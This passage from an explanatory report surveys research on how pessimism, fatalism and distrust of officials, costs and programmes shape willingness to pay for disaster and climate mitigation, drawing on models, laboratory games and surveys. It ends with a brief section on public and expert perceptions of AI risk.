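Ambiguity aversion can also reduce demand for protection if people are unsure whether the protection will work. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* examines a customer who does not know how likely the insurer is to pay a valid claim. The more she dislikes ambiguity, the less insurance she buys. A policy protects her against the original loss but adds a new uncertainty, and she is worst off if she pays the premium, has the loss and receives nothing.

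Taxpayers who fund a programme are in a similar position. Suppose a citizen fully believes the official 10% chance of catastrophe but thinks the programme will do only half of what the government promises. In the worked example, the benefit she sees in a little more mitigation is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, the same as for a citizen with δ = 0.5, so she also wants λ = 0.25 and spending of 0.31 per person.

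A researcher who asked only about partial mitigation could not tell this citizen, who doubts the programme, from Jeleva and Rossignol's distrustful pessimist. The researcher could tell them apart by asking what each would pay for a ban that both expected to work. The citizen would pay about 5, the same as someone who trusts the government completely, and the pessimist would pay up to 29.

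## Pessimism and its effect on support for mitigation

Jeleva and Rossignol's model includes only one kind of pessimism. In ordinary speech the word covers several other attitudes, and some of them have the opposite effect on what people will pay. Four of them need separate names:

- *Worst-case pessimism*, which ε measures in their model, means giving extra weight to the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.
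- *Alarm* means believing that a disaster is likely.
- *Fatalism* means believing that nothing anyone does will prevent the disaster or limit the damage.
- *Pessimism about others* means believing that other people or countries will not do their share.

Suppose a government fears an engineered virus and holds a vote on three proposals. The first is to join an international scheme that screens orders for synthetic DNA, which works only if most countries take part. The second is to ban the laboratory experiments most likely to create such a virus. The third is to stockpile masks and vaccines at home.

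An alarmed voter might support the ban, the screening scheme and the stockpile. A worst-case pessimist may care only about the ban, if she thinks the other measures would not rule out the worst outcome. A voter who is pessimistic about others would reject the screening scheme but support the stockpile, which protects the country whatever its neighbours do. A fatalist would vote against all three and keep the money. All four might tell a pollster that they are pessimistic about pandemics.

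### How a more frightened person can pay less

For a risk-neutral citizen, the value of a programme is

perceived benefit = perceived probability × believed effectiveness × loss

The benefit a person expects from a mitigation programme depends partly on its believed effectiveness, which is the share of the risk she thinks it would remove. Alarm raises the expected benefit by making the risk seem more probable. Worst-case pessimism has the same effect as expecting a larger loss, provided she thinks the programme would make the worst outcome less likely or less severe. Fatalism reduces believed effectiveness to nearly zero. Pessimism about other people also lowers it if the programme needs their help.

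As before, a calm citizen who thinks a programme would halve a 1% chance of losing 50,000 will pay up to 250. Her frightened neighbour puts the chance at 10% but thinks the programme would remove only 2% of the risk, so he will pay up to 0.10 × 0.02 × 50,000 = 100. Another neighbour, just as frightened, thinks the programme would halve the risk if other countries joined, but sees only a 4% chance that they will, so she will also pay up to 100. Either neighbour would pay more than the calm citizen if they expected the programme to remove more than 5% of the risk.

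Survey questions can mix up alarm and fatalism, because a respondent's estimate of the probability of disaster may or may not allow for efforts to prevent it. *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, 2026) cites an international survey in which about 60% of people in high-income countries thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction *if nothing is done to limit it*. That condition makes a large difference, so the result need not conflict with median extinction estimates of around 5%. Someone who thinks extinction is likely without action and very unlikely with it has more reason to pay for mitigation than almost anyone.

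### Who waits for better evidence

Jeleva and Rossignol (2019) use a two-period model to ask what kind of person would wait for evidence before committing society to a decision. The government must first authorise or ban a new product that may be harmful. Researchers then report, and the government decides again. It can lift a ban, but it cannot undo an authorisation, perhaps because the product is a chemical that stays in the soil. Jeleva and Rossignol define precaution as temporarily banning a product that one would have authorised if the decision were reversible.

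As in their earlier model, a citizen divides her distrust, δ, between the best and worst cases. The share that goes to the best case is her optimism, α. Research reduces δ, and the freed weight moves to "harmless" if the results are reassuring or to "harmful" if they are alarming. She also puts the chance of reassuring results at α.

Suppose the official probability of harm is 10%, δ is 0.5, and research would remove all of that distrust. The citizen will then put the risk at 5% after reassuring results and 55% after alarming ones. In each period, the product brings benefits worth 33 and, if it is harmful, does damage worth 100.

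| Citizen | Perceived risk now | Expected chance of reassuring results | Value of authorising now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete optimist (α = 1) | 5% | 100% | 56 | 28 |
| In between (α = 0.5) | 30% | 50% | 6 | 14 |
| Complete pessimist (α = 0) | 55% | 0% | −44 | 0 |

For the citizen in between, authorising now is worth 33 − 30 = 3 in each period, or 6 in total. If she waits, she gets nothing in the first period. But she sees a 50% chance of reassuring results, after which the product would be worth 33 − 5 = 28, so waiting is worth 14. The complete optimist already expects good news, so he sees no point in waiting for it. The complete pessimist also bans the product, but she would do so even if she could reverse an authorisation. She expects the research only to confirm her fears. If the research cost 5, only the citizen in between would want to pay for it.

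More generally, a citizen chooses precaution when the product's benefit, as a fraction of the possible harm, falls within a range of width

α(1 − α)(δ − δ′) / (2 − α)

where δ′ is the distrust that remains after the research. The width is zero for both extremes and grows with the amount of doubt that research can remove. In the example, the citizen in between chooses precaution if the benefit is between 30 and about 38.

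Precaution also becomes less common if someone else will make the second decision. A citizen has no reason to wait if she expects a successor to keep the ban whatever the researchers find. Jeleva and Rossignol show that elected governments choose precaution less often than would be best for voters on average.

The result depends on the assumption that pessimists expect research to produce alarming findings. Someone who dreads the worst case but thinks the research might go either way would value the evidence. The result also depends on the model's assumption that authorisation is the irreversible step. With a flood wall, the irreversible step is building the protection, and waiting for evidence leaves the town exposed. In that case, moderate people might be the ones who delay.

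### People who expect the world to end

If alarm led to resignation, people who expect the world to end soon should be the most clearly resigned. Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied such people in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. The questionnaire measured how soon respondents expected the end, whether they thought humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they felt they had over it, and whether they thought it would be good or bad.

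The researchers then randomly assigned each respondent one of five kinds of global risk to consider. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the questions about extreme action included devoting a huge part of the national budget to the problem and imposing martial law. People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and supported extreme action more. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk. Those who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support extreme action.

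This fits the formula fairly well, because a person who thinks God has fixed the outcome has little reason to believe a government programme could change it. It is harder to explain why people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of risk, yet also supported extreme action more. Billet suggested to DW, the German broadcaster, that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe they have a part to play and expect a utopia afterwards. That may explain their tolerance of risk but doesn't fully explain their support for extreme action.

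The patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but they are still only correlations. Support for martial law is also a poor guide to how much tax people would pay. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, however, describes the evidence linking end-times beliefs to climate attitudes as mixed, and mentions young American evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

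### People who think it is too late

Most research on fatalism concerns climate change. In two sets of cross-national surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, people who saw climate change as dangerous were more willing to pay to address it and to change their behaviour, while those who believed it was unstoppable were less willing, as the formula predicts. These are correlations too, and people who don't want to pay may justify their reluctance by believing that paying is useless.

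Fatalists are a minority in most surveys. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports that 11% to 12% of 1,431 Canadians surveyed in August and September 2025 thought climate action no longer mattered. Respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians thought so. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* classifies 11.1% of English people aged 50 and over as aware of the risk but fatalistic. In the United States, 60% disagreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming, according to George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025).

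People also seem to think that society can reduce the risk of human extinction. In one of Coleman and colleagues' samples, 67% leaned towards agreeing that it could do so meaningfully this century. Participants in another sample rated governments as more able to reduce the risk than companies, charities or social movements. Fatalism is therefore unlikely to be the main reason extinction ranks so low among public priorities.

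Researchers define climate "doomers" differently. Ross uses the word for people who think action is useless, which is fatalism. Bilén and colleagues use it for people who believe that scientists project worse climate impacts and a large fall in world population or income per person by 2100, which is closer to alarm. The team began its project because it saw that such people might either demand extreme policies or give up because policy no longer seemed to matter. The formula allows both reactions, depending on whether people think the policies would work.

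People who are distressed about climate change do not usually seem to feel helpless. In *Evidence for motivated control?*, Hanss, Charles and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey from several countries and another from Germany. People with stronger negative feelings about climate change were more likely to believe that they, and people acting together, could help, and took more action. The researchers suggest that distress makes people want to believe they can do something. People who take action may also pay more attention to the problem and become more distressed, and surveys taken at a single time cannot rule this out.

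Distrust of government may produce fatalism. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* followed members of the public who met to learn about and discuss cutting net carbon emissions to zero. Many became more pessimistic about reaching the goal as they learned what it involved. The researchers think this happened because participants saw that only the state could reach it and did not trust the state to do so. They inferred this from the discussions and did not test it. If they are right, someone could accept the official estimate in full and still see little point in paying for mitigation.

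### Expecting others not to pay

The greater a person believes the risk to be, the more pessimistic she can be about others and still have reason to contribute. In the disaster game with six players, each has €40 and an equal share of the target is €20. To simplify, suppose one player must decide all at once whether to give her €20, and the group can't reach the target without it. If the chance of losing everything after a failure is 90%, she does better on average by giving as long as she thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the others will pay their full share. If the chance of loss is 70%, that threshold rises to 43%. At 50%, she gains nothing on average from giving, even if she is certain the others will pay. Too much confidence can also reduce contributions, because a player who expects the others to reach the target without her can keep her money.

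*We care, but delegate* (Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frightening message increases cooperation in such a game. One experiment was online with a representative sample of Italians, and another was in a laboratory with students, who played for real money. Some participants watched a video about future natural disasters in Italy, and others one about migration caused by climate change. The disaster video made people more concerned, raised the amount they thought everyone ought to contribute, and increased donations to environmental causes, but it did not increase contributions in the game.

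The researchers attribute this to participants thinking that others should contribute but expecting that they wouldn't. A contribution is wasted if the group fails, whereas a donation to charity does some good whatever others do. In the laboratory, the disaster video also led people to give more weight to unlikely losses, a tendency close to worst-case pessimism, but this extra weight did not predict how much they contributed. The evidence about expectations is weaker than the evidence about the video because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but only measured the expectations.

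Participants who trusted institutions more responded to climate risks by donating more but contributing less in the game and expecting less of the other players. Capezzone and colleagues suggest that these people were leaving the problem to institutions. If so, trust in institutions does not always make people more willing to contribute themselves.

People often underestimate how much others would do. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* reports that 69% of people worldwide said they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. Delegates at the United Nations Environment Assembly guessed 37% on average, according to *Underestimating support for climate action limits political decision making, study says* (Deng, 2025). Saying yes in an interview doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the share who would pay is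 probably lower than 69%. But cooperation depends partly on what people think others are willing to do, and Capezzone and colleagues cite an experiment in which correcting such underestimates increased donations, especially among climate sceptics.

Pessimism about others need not reduce support for laws and taxes. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 62% of Americans thought countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, nine points more than in an earlier survey. Yet 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, that the federal government was doing too little. The two views are compatible, though these figures do not show how many people held both. A national law makes everyone in the country contribute, so people need not rely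 on their neighbours' goodwill, but it cannot make other countries contribute.

### Whether frightening messages create fatalists

In July 2025, the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost. About 18% of the Canadians in Ross's survey remembered the headline, and those who had come across it often reported feeling helpless and anxious. Up to 37% of people who used the social network Bluesky were doomers, about three times the national share. Bleak messages may turn people into doomers, but doomers may also be more likely to notice such headlines, remember them and join networks where others share them. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

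Experiments can test whether pessimistic forecasts change support for mitigation, because researchers decide at random who sees which forecast. In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) showed each of 3,019 Spaniards one of six forecasts for 2100. The mildest had warming of 1.5°C and 15% more extreme weather events, and the worst had 4°C and 200% more. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, their support for public spending on measures such as renewable energy plants and for higher taxes to pay for them. Neither rating differed significantly between the forecasts, among either left-wing or right-wing respondents. In a second survey of 3,997 people, the researchers kept warming at 2.5°C and varied the kind of disaster, such as floods or heatwaves, and again found no consistent effect.

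If bleak forecasts made many people fatalistic, support should have fallen as the forecasts got worse, unless greater alarm offset this. Rodon and colleagues did not ask whether people thought the measures would work, so they could not tell whether the two effects had cancelled out. It seems more likely that a graph about 2100 had little effect on anyone. Only about 330 people saw each of the six forecasts, so the first survey could also have missed small changes.

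A much larger experiment did find some harm. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other. But it reduced support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change, and it reduced the effort participants put into a tedious task that paid for real trees. The drop in effort may be partly due to time, since the interventions that reduced planting also took longest to complete. Doubters may have turned against climate policy just because they disliked the message, and probably not because they had concluded it was too late.

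Even messages that work tend to have small effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel et al. (2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

*Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) is a registered plan for an experiment on about 10,000 Americans that may clarify how alarm affects support for climate policy. Some participants would see scientific projections of climate impacts, and others would see the same projections together with forecasts of economic and population growth. The researchers predicted that both versions would increase support for moderate policies, and that the version with growth forecasts would reduce support for extreme ones, such as bans on fossil fuels. The planned measures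 include hope, anxiety and a choice between keeping a bonus and using it to cut emissions. They do not include a direct question about how much of the danger people think action could still prevent, which researchers would need to distinguish fatalists from people who are only frightened.

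## What experiments and surveys show about distrust and payment

In Jeleva and Rossignol's model, a citizen who distrusts an official estimate wants less partial mitigation. But doubts about the loss, the remedy or whoever spends the money can also lower what she pays, and most researchers have studied only one kind of doubt at a time. To identify the effect of any one doubt, researchers first need to know what people pay when they have no reason to doubt.

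### Paying to remove a risk that nobody doubts

Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, gave €20 each to 91 people in a Rome laboratory, most of them students, and told them they had a 5% chance of losing it all. Participants named the most they would pay to remove the risk. A computer then picked a price at random between €0 and €20. If a participant's offer was higher than the price, she paid the price and kept the rest of the money. Otherwise, she took the gamble. Participants did best by answering honestly, because their answers affected whether they bought the protection but not its price.

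Each participant made an offer in two situations. In one, the computer drew separately for each person, while in the other a single draw decided whether everybody in the session lost their money. The chance and size of the loss were the same in both, and each payment protected only the person who made it. Yet the average offer was €2.21 when people faced the risk separately and €1.92, or 13% less, when they faced it together. Manghi and Di Cagno call this the *shared burden effect*.

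Both offers were about twice the expected loss of €1. The researchers had used each participant's earlier answers about larger, hypothetical sums to estimate how heavily that person weighed a 5% chance of loss. The median participant treated it as an 11% chance, which would make protection worth about €2.20. The average weight was 16%, which would make protection worth about €3.20. The median weight is close to what Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives for a 5% chance.

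It is less clear why they paid less when everyone shared the risk. They could not have been relying on others to pay, because nobody else's payment would have protected them. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that people are less averse to a loss they share, but participants' measured loss aversion did not predict how much their two offers differed. Perhaps people mind losing money less when everyone else in the room loses it too.

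The researchers also asked participants to imagine having €100,000. On average, participants said they would pay about €54,000 to eliminate the risk of a fatal illness and about €42,000 to eliminate the risk of nuclear war. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people may think one danger is more likely than the other, or may doubt that any payment could rule out nuclear war.

The laboratory result comes from a small group of students who could lose only €20. If it holds more widely, people will pay less to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent an equally likely private loss, even if they fully trust the official figures. Researchers could easily mistake this gap for distrust.

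### A leader who may exaggerate the cost

The political scientists Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline gave players in a disaster game a reason to distrust their leader. They first reported the experiment in *Who Do You Trust?* (2023) and describe how it worked in *Climate Games* (2024). Four "citizens" each started with 135 tokens and had to pay for a levee before a flood arrived. If they raised too little, they were certain to lose everything.

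The citizens knew only that the levee would cost 80, 160, 240, 320 or 400 tokens, each equally likely. A fifth player, the leader, knew the true cost and sent the citizens a message naming one of the five amounts, not necessarily the true one. The citizens then guessed the true cost, with a bonus for guessing correctly, and decided separately how much to pay.

The leader started with 75 tokens, could not contribute, and also lost everything in a flood. In the control condition, she could not earn more than her 75 tokens, so she had no reason to lie. In the other condition, she received a quarter of whatever the citizens paid beyond the true cost. If the levee cost 80 and the citizens believed her when she said 400, they would overpay by 320 and she would gain 80 tokens, more than doubling her money.

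Citizens who ignore such a leader have to guess how much to pay. The table shows what happens if all four pay the same amount.

| Each citizen pays | Chance that the levee gets built | Tokens left if it does | Average tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 115 | 23 |
| 40 | 40% | 95 | 38 |
| 60 | 60% | 75 | 45 |
| 80 | 80% | 55 | 44 |
| 100 | 100% | 35 | 35 |

Citizens who distrust the leader do best to pay 60 each, which leaves a 40% chance of a flood. Citizens who trust an honest leader also pay 60 on average, but they pay 20 when the levee is cheap and 100 when it is expensive. They never suffer a flood, and they keep 75 tokens on average instead of 45. In this game, distrust can do harm without reducing the average payment, because people no longer know when to pay more.

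The researchers ran the game online with American adults, who could earn up to $1.35, and in a laboratory with students, who could earn up to $27. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* mentions thirty students in groups of five, which would mean only six leaders. But the students and the online players behaved similarly.

Overall, 41% of players believed the cost their leader named. They were most suspicious when that cost was high, especially if the leader could profit from it. When leaders said the cost was 400 tokens, 32% of players in the control condition believed them, compared with 20% in the condition where leaders could profit. In the control condition, 61% paid their full share of the 400 tokens, compared with 51% when leaders could profit.

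These differences are modest compared with the underlying distrust. Even when the leader had nothing to gain from lying, about two-thirds of citizens did not believe that the levee cost 400. Since 61% paid the full 100 tokens and only 32% believed the figure, at least 29% paid in full without believing they needed to. They may have feared losing everything by paying too little.

When a group needs every member to pay, a ten-point fall in the share of people who pay can greatly reduce its chance of success. If the levee really costs 400, the four citizens decide independently, and nobody pays more than 100, the chance that all four pay in full is about 14% when each has a 61% chance of doing so, and about 7% when each has a 51% chance. Some players may have paid extra, so real groups could have done better. If the leader was exaggerating, the citizens who refused to pay 100 may have saved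 money without causing a flood.

The experiment tested distrust of a stated cost, not of a stated probability. Everyone knew that the flood would come unless they built the levee and that the levee would work. The leader could not take their money and leave the levee unbuilt. Citizens who disbelieved her still wanted the levee but thought they could get it for less.

Andrews and colleagues think voters draw a similar distinction between policies. They compare two carbon taxes proposed in Washington State. The first would have balanced the new tax with cuts to other taxes, and voters rejected it in 2016. The second would have given legislators money to invest in conservation and clean energy, with some freedom over how to spend it. Voters rejected it in 2018, partly because of that freedom. Since the first tax also failed, removing the opportunity for misuse is not enough to win a vote.

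Players do not seem to distrust all leaders. In another of the team's games, with 479 online players, a randomly chosen leader moved first but knew no more than anyone else. Players could make a safe contribution, make a risky one that would either double or fail, or keep their money. When the leader made a safe contribution, 53% of followers did too, compared with 32% when she did not. Followers also tended to copy leaders who made a risky contribution or kept their money.

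Leaders can distrust citizens too. In a third game, a "policymaker" could use a free technology that might prevent the disaster outright. Four citizens could also prevent it by contributing enough money. They knew whether the policymaker had used the technology, but not how likely it was to work, and they contributed about the same whether or not it had been used. Yet only 39% of policymakers used the technology when it had a 10% chance of working, compared with 99% when it had a 90% chance. Andrews and colleagues think the others gave up this chance of preventing the disaster because they feared that citizens would stop contributing. The technology could do no harm in the game, but it stood for geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, which in reality costs money and has side effects.

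### Assuming that big problems need expensive solutions

People may misjudge the cost of prevention even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Andrews and a colleague, John Barry Ryan, tested this with university students in another disaster game. Groups of four learned exactly how much each player would lose if they failed to prevent a disaster, from 1 to 30 of their 40 tokens, but not how much prevention would cost. The computer chose the two numbers independently, and the researchers told players this.

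When a disaster would do more damage, players nevertheless guessed that preventing it cost more, and they contributed more. Andrews and Ryan call this *cost conflation*. According to *Preferences for Prevention* (2023), it led players to pay too little to stop small disasters and too much to stop large ones that were cheap to prevent.

Cost conflation, the assumption that a larger loss also costs more to prevent, could make an alarming estimate less persuasive. Halving a 1% chance of losing 50,000 is worth 250 to a risk-neutral citizen, so she opposes a programme that would do this if it costs her 300. If officials announce that the loss would really be 100,000, the programme is worth 500 and she should support it. But if she assumes that the cost has also doubled, to 600, she will still oppose it, even though she believes the new estimate.

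The students in the game paid more when the damage was greater, so conflation did not discourage them overall. But the game capped the possible cost, and players knew that the group could afford it. Voters have no such assurance about the cost of preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war. *Preferences for Prevention* also presents evidence that too much emphasis on the damage can undermine prevention because people see the problem as too big to solve. Officials who announce a frightening risk might therefore do well to also announce the cost of reducing it, though citizens may not believe that figure either.

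### How distrust distorts surveys

In a laboratory, the computer applies the probability that the researcher announces, but in a stated-preference survey the researcher can only describe a risk and a programme and hope that people answer as if both were real. *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson, 2009) distinguishes three ways people may respond when the description conflicts with what they already believe. They may accept it for the purposes of the survey, reject it and then refuse to answer or choose to pay nothing, or change the part they find implausible without saying so and answer a different question from the one asked.

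Researchers can usually tell when someone refuses to answer, but they still have to decide how to treat the refusal. Suppose 80 of 100 people would pay 50 for a flood programme, and the other 20 say zero because they distrust the government. The average is 40 if the researcher counts the zeros and 50 if she removes them. If the 20 would pay 200 for the same protection from somebody they trusted, the average value of the protection is 80. A researcher who removes the zeros is in effect assuming that distrustful people value safety as much as everyone else, when they may value it more or less.

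It is harder to notice when respondents replace the stated risk with their own estimate. For example, a survey might state the health risk from a toxic waste site, while a third of respondents privately think the risk is ten times higher. If payment rises in proportion to perceived risk, and people who accept the stated figure would pay 100 to remove the risk, the others would pay 1,000. The average would be 400, and a researcher who assumed that everyone had accepted the stated risk would report four times the true value of removing it.

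A man whose relatives had heart attacks at 50 might ignore a survey's statement that his own heart disease would begin at 70. Cameron and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a survey of American adults about blood tests that could lower their risk of serious illnesses. The survey stated when each illness would begin. After each choice, it asked people when they would start to value each test's benefits highly, and they could answer "never".

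The researchers then estimated what people would have paid if they had accepted the stated timing. Most estimates rose for illnesses that would begin immediately. For example, a 60-year-old's willingness to pay to cut the risk of a long, fatal illness by one in a million rose from less than $1 to $6.93. Almost all the estimates fell for illnesses that would begin in 20 years. Disbelief had therefore made willingness to pay look too low for some illnesses and too high for others.

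These corrections depend on taking the follow-up answers literally. Someone who expects a test to work at once might still not value it highly until she is older. People who don't want a test may also justify their choice by saying it would never benefit them, and Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may partly reflect willingness to pay. The doubts in this survey were about the remedy, specifically when a private health programme would help the respondent. A survey on catastrophic risk could ask similar questions about the stated probability.

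Cameron and colleagues also point out that researchers may not always want to remove the effect of disbelief. A researcher predicting how people will vote should leave it in, because voters will have the same doubts when they vote. Researchers have a better reason to correct for it when they want to estimate what the protection would be worth to fully informed people.

### When people distrust whoever runs the programme

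Distrust of an institution can lead people to dismiss its programmes without comparing costs and benefits. *Distortions in willingness-to-pay for public goods induced by endemic distrust in institutions* (Kassahun, Swait and Jacobsen, 2021) presents a statistical model of this behaviour. Standard models assume that people consider every option in a survey, so they cannot distinguish someone who rules out an option because she distrusts the provider from someone who doesn't want the service or can't afford it.

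Kassahun and colleagues tried to separate distrust from lack of money. They found that a standard model underestimated the value of better services to people with little distrust and overestimated it for people with a lot. One would expect this if the model spreads the effect of distrust across everyone. An average for the whole population could then look reasonable but be wrong for both groups.

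In two surveys about cleaner air in China, distrust of government also led some people to protest against the question and others to change the amount they offered. Ignoring these reactions could bias estimates of willingness to pay by as much as 20%.

The most direct way to measure distrust of whoever spends the money is to offer the same project under different management. Zambrano‐Monserrate (2024), in *Trust, corruption, and willingness to pay for improved environmental goods*, tested this with an urban regeneration project in a developing country. The surveys were identical except that one group read that the municipality would manage the money and another read that an international non-governmental organisation would. People were willing to pay almost six times as much for green spaces when the organisation was in charge.

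If the sixfold difference reflected only how much of their money people expected to reach the project, they might have expected 90% to get there through the organisation and 15% through the municipality. But they may also have thought that the organisation would do better work, or that the municipality should pay for parks out of taxes it already collects. The comparison shows how much the choice of manager can affect willingness to pay, but it cannot separate concern about dishonesty from these other concerns. It also involved parks rather than protection from disaster, and people may care less about who manages a levee if they think their lives depend on it.

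Corruption can also make people reluctant to contribute money, because officials can steal it more easily than they can steal labour, such as a day's work on a flood wall. Some economists argue that this is partly why surveys in poorer countries report low willingness to pay, and that people might offer more if they could contribute labour instead.

Distrust of government can raise the amounts people say they would pay, because someone who doubts that the government will ever collect the money can state a high amount without expecting to pay it. In one field experiment, researchers gave respondents' choices financial consequences so that they would be more likely to expect to pay. The results implied that, without this step, such doubts would inflate estimates of willingness to pay among people on low incomes by a factor of at least 1.72.

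### Telling people what a disaster did

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Prevent Natural Disasters?*, Guiso and Jappelli (2024) tested whether people will pay more for protection once they know how much harm a disaster can do. In January 2024, they surveyed about 5,000 Italians on whether they would support a public fund to protect areas at risk of floods and landslides, and how much they would contribute each year. Among people who received no extra information, 52% supported the fund, 18% opposed it and 30% didn't know. The supporters offered an average of €63 a year, although half offered €25 or less.

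Before answering, a randomly chosen group read about the floods that had struck Romagna, in northern Italy, eight months earlier. The text said that 21 waterways had burst their banks, killing 15 people and displacing about 40,000. Another group read the same text plus a sentence that put the damage at nearly €9 billion. Support was 9 percentage points higher in the group that read only about the victims and 7 points higher in the one that also read about the damage. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so mentioning the cost seems to have added little.

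Guiso and Jappelli also estimate that reading about the victims raised willingness to pay by €29. This figure probably overstates the increase in actual payments, because it comes from a model for data with many zero answers, which estimates an underlying willingness to pay that can be negative for people who pay nothing. They calculate that if everyone in Italy read the text, the fund would collect about €268 million more each year from 25 million households. That is roughly €11 per household, an increase of about a third.

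The same experiment tested how pessimism about other people affects support. Half of all respondents, again chosen at random, read that the policy would fail if only a few people contributed. This lowered support by 6 points, although Guiso and Jappelli had thought it might encourage people by making their own contribution seem more important. The message offset most of the increase from the flood information, so people who read both were only 2 or 3 points more likely to support the fund than people who read neither.

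Reading about the floods had no detectable effect three months later, when the researchers asked people about the fund again. People with a university degree also responded less than others. They were already more likely to support the fund, and Guiso and Jappelli think they probably knew more about the danger.

The flood text described a loss but gave no probability, so it mainly addressed doubts about how bad a flood could be. But three months before the experiment, the researchers had asked the same people how likely a climate-related natural disaster was in Italy within five years. People who gave higher probabilities were more willing to pay. Respondents' estimates for another pandemic, a nuclear war or a financial collapse did not predict support for the flood fund, which suggests that the result was not simply due to general pessimism.

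Reading about the victims seemed to raise support more among people who had thought a disaster less likely. The increase was 10 points among those whose earlier estimate was well below average, and about 6 points among those whose estimate was well above it. Some people may therefore have concluded that floods were more likely as well as more harmful. The estimates of these effects are too imprecise to be sure, and the researchers did not ask people for a new probability after reading the text.

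Trust had little chance to affect these results, because Italians had seen the Romagna floods on the news and did not need to take an official's word for what had happened. They would need much more trust to believe an announcement about a future pandemic, and people who distrust the government might respond to it quite differently.

### Wrong about the past but willing to pay

People who have the facts wrong may be more willing to pay than people who have them right. *Do More Informed Citizens Make Better Climate Policy Decisions?* (Lokshin, Torre and colleagues, 2024) used a 2023 survey in 37 countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. The survey asked how many people had died in the 1984 Bhopal chemical leak, the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, the 2010 Haiti earthquake and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

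Most people underestimated the deaths in Bhopal and Haiti and greatly overestimated those from the nuclear accidents. More than three-quarters thought that Chernobyl had killed over 10,000 people, while the estimates that Lokshin and colleagues use range from 50 direct deaths to 4,000 in the long run. About 92% gave a figure for Fukushima far above the number of radiation deaths, which is close to zero. Some of them may have been thinking of the tsunami that caused the accident and killed more than 19,500 people, so their answers may not show ignorance.

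People who overestimated the deaths more were more willing to pay higher taxes to fight global warming. The difference was 2.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of overestimation, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. The pattern was similar for taxes to reduce pollution and protect wildlife.

Lokshin and colleagues doubt that beliefs about past deaths cause people to support climate taxes. They suggest that some people are more sensitive to threats in general, and so remember disasters as deadlier and worry more about the climate. People who had felt anxious in the week before the survey were indeed less accurate about the deaths and more willing to pay. Alarming news coverage could have the same two effects. If either explanation is right, correcting people's beliefs about Chernobyl would do little to change what they would pay.

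The study offers only indirect evidence about the effect of doubting a loss, because the researchers measured what people believed about the number of deaths and did not try to change those beliefs. They also did not ask whether people had heard the official death tolls and disbelieved them. Someone who thinks Chernobyl killed a million people may distrust the authorities or may never have heard the official figure. More than a third of respondents answered "do not know" for all four disasters.

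### Doubting the probability itself

Few researchers have varied how much people trust the stated probability of a catastrophe and then measured what those people would pay. Manghi and Di Cagno's participants had no reason to doubt the 5%. Players in the levee game knew that a flood would come if they raised too little. Zambrano‐Monserrate's respondents were paying for parks, and Guiso and Jappelli's respondents read about a flood that had already happened. These experiments show that distrust of a price or a spender can lower payment, but they don't test whether distrust of a probability does too.

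A small change to the levee game would test this. The leader would know the chance of a flood instead of the cost of the levee, and each contribution would lower that chance a little. Some leaders would be tempted to exaggerate the danger because they would earn more if citizens paid more, and others to play it down because they would earn more if citizens paid less. Citizens would know their leader's incentive, and researchers would compare their payments with those of citizens who heard the same flood estimate from a leader with nothing to gain.

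If Jeleva and Rossignol are right, citizens should pay less whether they suspect a self-interested leader of exaggerating the danger or of hiding it. If people instead replace an estimate they distrust with their own guess, they should pay less when they suspect exaggeration and more when they suspect the leader is hiding the danger.

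## Public reactions to warnings about AI

Some of the people who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity also build and sell it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead rival companies, endorsed the idea. Experts disagree widely about the danger, so members of the public have to judge for themselves how likely it is, as well as why people who build AI are warning them about it.

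### How voters and AI researchers rate the dangers

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 ways in which AI might harm societies, from lost privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the harms as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the gap was roughly twice as large for damage as for likelihood. Voters also thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did.

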